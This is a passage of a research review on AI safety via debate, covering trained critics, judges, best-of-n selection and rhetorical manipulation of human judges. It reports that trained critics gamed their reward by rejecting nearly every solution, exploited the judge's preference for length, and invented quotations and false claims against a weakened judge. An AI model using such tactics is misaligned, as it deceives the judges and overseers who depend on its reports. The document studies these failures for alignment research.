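Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. This is only two percentage points, and the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. The more important result is that with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued instead of falling. Without an answer key, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that declines afterwards is risky.

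The critic also seems to have kept the judge working through the solution step by step. Without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and it accepted claims that the proposer hadn't justified.

The team then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, letting the proposer answer the critic improved both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's accuracy, whereas the extra turn had brought no benefit with the standard judge. A reply may therefore help more when the judge can't check the answer for itself. Most of the judges used by Elasky and colleagues could check it.

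### The reward overrides the prompt

Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. One told it to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and reported only errors that changed the answer. The other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end they rarely did, and they behaved the same way under both prompts.

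This result limits what any flaw-finding prompt can achieve. The comparison of three prompts showed that careful wording can make an untrained critic more accurate, but if training then rewards the critic for every rejection, it will learn to seek rejections regardless of the prompt. Telling the critic that it may answer "No flaw found" is of little use if that answer always lowers its reward.

The trained critic made some good objections, pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and these convinced the judge. It also objected to harmless ambiguities in the wording of the problem, but these objections won only a few votes and seldom a majority. Against the weakened judge, it routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question.

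Kenton and colleagues accept some of this because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so a critic may argue falsely as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who has to argue the case regardless of guilt. That is reasonable for training a proposer, but a judge who reads flaw reports to decide what to believe needs the reports to be true. Good results for the proposer therefore don't show that the trained critic would be a good adviser.

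### How critics won by writing more

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour long responses, and the critic had learned to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, the proposer can no longer learn any mathematics from the reward.

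The critic also had an advantage because it saw the solution first and could adapt its attack to it, while the proposer had to write a solution that would withstand any objection.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all restored the balance. Under these limits, critics still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. A short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

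A cap on the whole list of flaws could restrain a critic that is rewarded for winning, ideally with a penalty for each flaw that a checker rejects. R-Debater's limit on the length of each flaw report wouldn't restrain it.

### Why convincing the judge of the truth was harder

The critic's reward levelled off early in training, so the team tested whether it could do better. They stopped training the proposer and ran two experiments that used the answer key to reward the critic. In the first, they rewarded it for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, they rewarded it only if the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

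The critic could therefore learn to recognise right answers but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its vote too rarely. Knowing more than the judge, one of the two conditions for a useful critic, wasn't enough.

Kenton and colleagues think that pointing out mistakes is much easier to learn than convincing the judge of the truth. In an ordinary debate, the critic only has to cast doubt on the solution, and one skipped step may be enough. To convince the judge of the truth, the critic has to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. The judge rules only on the final answer, so if it finds a bad step, it may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is wrong.

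The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments' rewards aren't on the same scale, and the team didn't study the transcripts in detail. But a critic that advises a judge needs the harder kind of training, since the judge relies on its approval as well as its objections.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated them with best-of-n selection, which means generating n responses and keeping those that score best with the judge. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the judge prefers.

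An invented example shows how this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the judge's favourite 10% of answers are all wrong, and 60% of the rest are right. A randomly chosen answer is right 54% of the time. If we draw ten answers and keep the judge's favourite, it has a 65% chance of coming from the bad 10%, so accuracy falls to 21%.

Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the main judge. On ten programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, selecting the judge's top-rated solutions lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this loss, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The improvement was larger than the gain from letting the proposer think for longer.

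Choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the solutions, compared with taking whatever the prompted critic wrote. A flaw-finding prompt may therefore provide most of the benefit without training the critic. But the main experiments covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small effect.

In preliminary training runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer were no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because a proposer has little chance to adapt to a fixed critic when it only picks the best of ten or twenty solutions, but over a long training run it may learn which errors the critic misses.

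The benefit also varied by task. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal reduced accuracy. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, selecting the judge's favourites raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so the judge's preferences were mostly sound.

To save money, the team turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning. The critic often reported several supposed flaws and then retracted them before it found a real one. By then, the judge had good grounds to distrust it, which is another reason for a critic to finish reasoning before it reports anything.

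### Rhetoric and human judges

How a debater argues can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University had 369 people each read one of 68 debates about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used rhetorical manipulation, such as fallacies, jargon or extra length. The two sides used it equally often, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

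The manipulation shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the manipulation from one side to the other would therefore change a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. Fallacies alone shifted verdicts by 7.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The effects of the other individual techniques were not significant either, because only a fraction of the participants saw each one.

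The researchers showed people a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary bad rhetoric. But training debaters against a model judge also selects for whatever moves that judge, so the screening makes the study more relevant to trained debaters. The study suggests that some of what they learn would work on people too.

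Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing manipulation may protect people from it, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more likely to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

A judge's score at naming fallacies also doesn't show whether a fallacy would change its verdict. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models' resistance to fallacies with a benchmark called LoFa. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, then gave it up to three fallacious arguments for a wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided switching to the wrong answer in about 71% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in about 90%. These are old models, and the team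 tested the closed ones between May and July 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. False information in the arguments may also account for some of their force.

The Brown study did not test whether a critic could prevent the shift. Liu and colleagues added fallacies to one side's speeches but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody in the debate responded to the fallacies. Researchers could repeat the study with a short flaw report after each manipulated speech, and give some participants false reports about the unmanipulated debates. If the true reports reduced the shift and the false ones changed few verdicts, that would be good evidence that flaw reports protect human judges.
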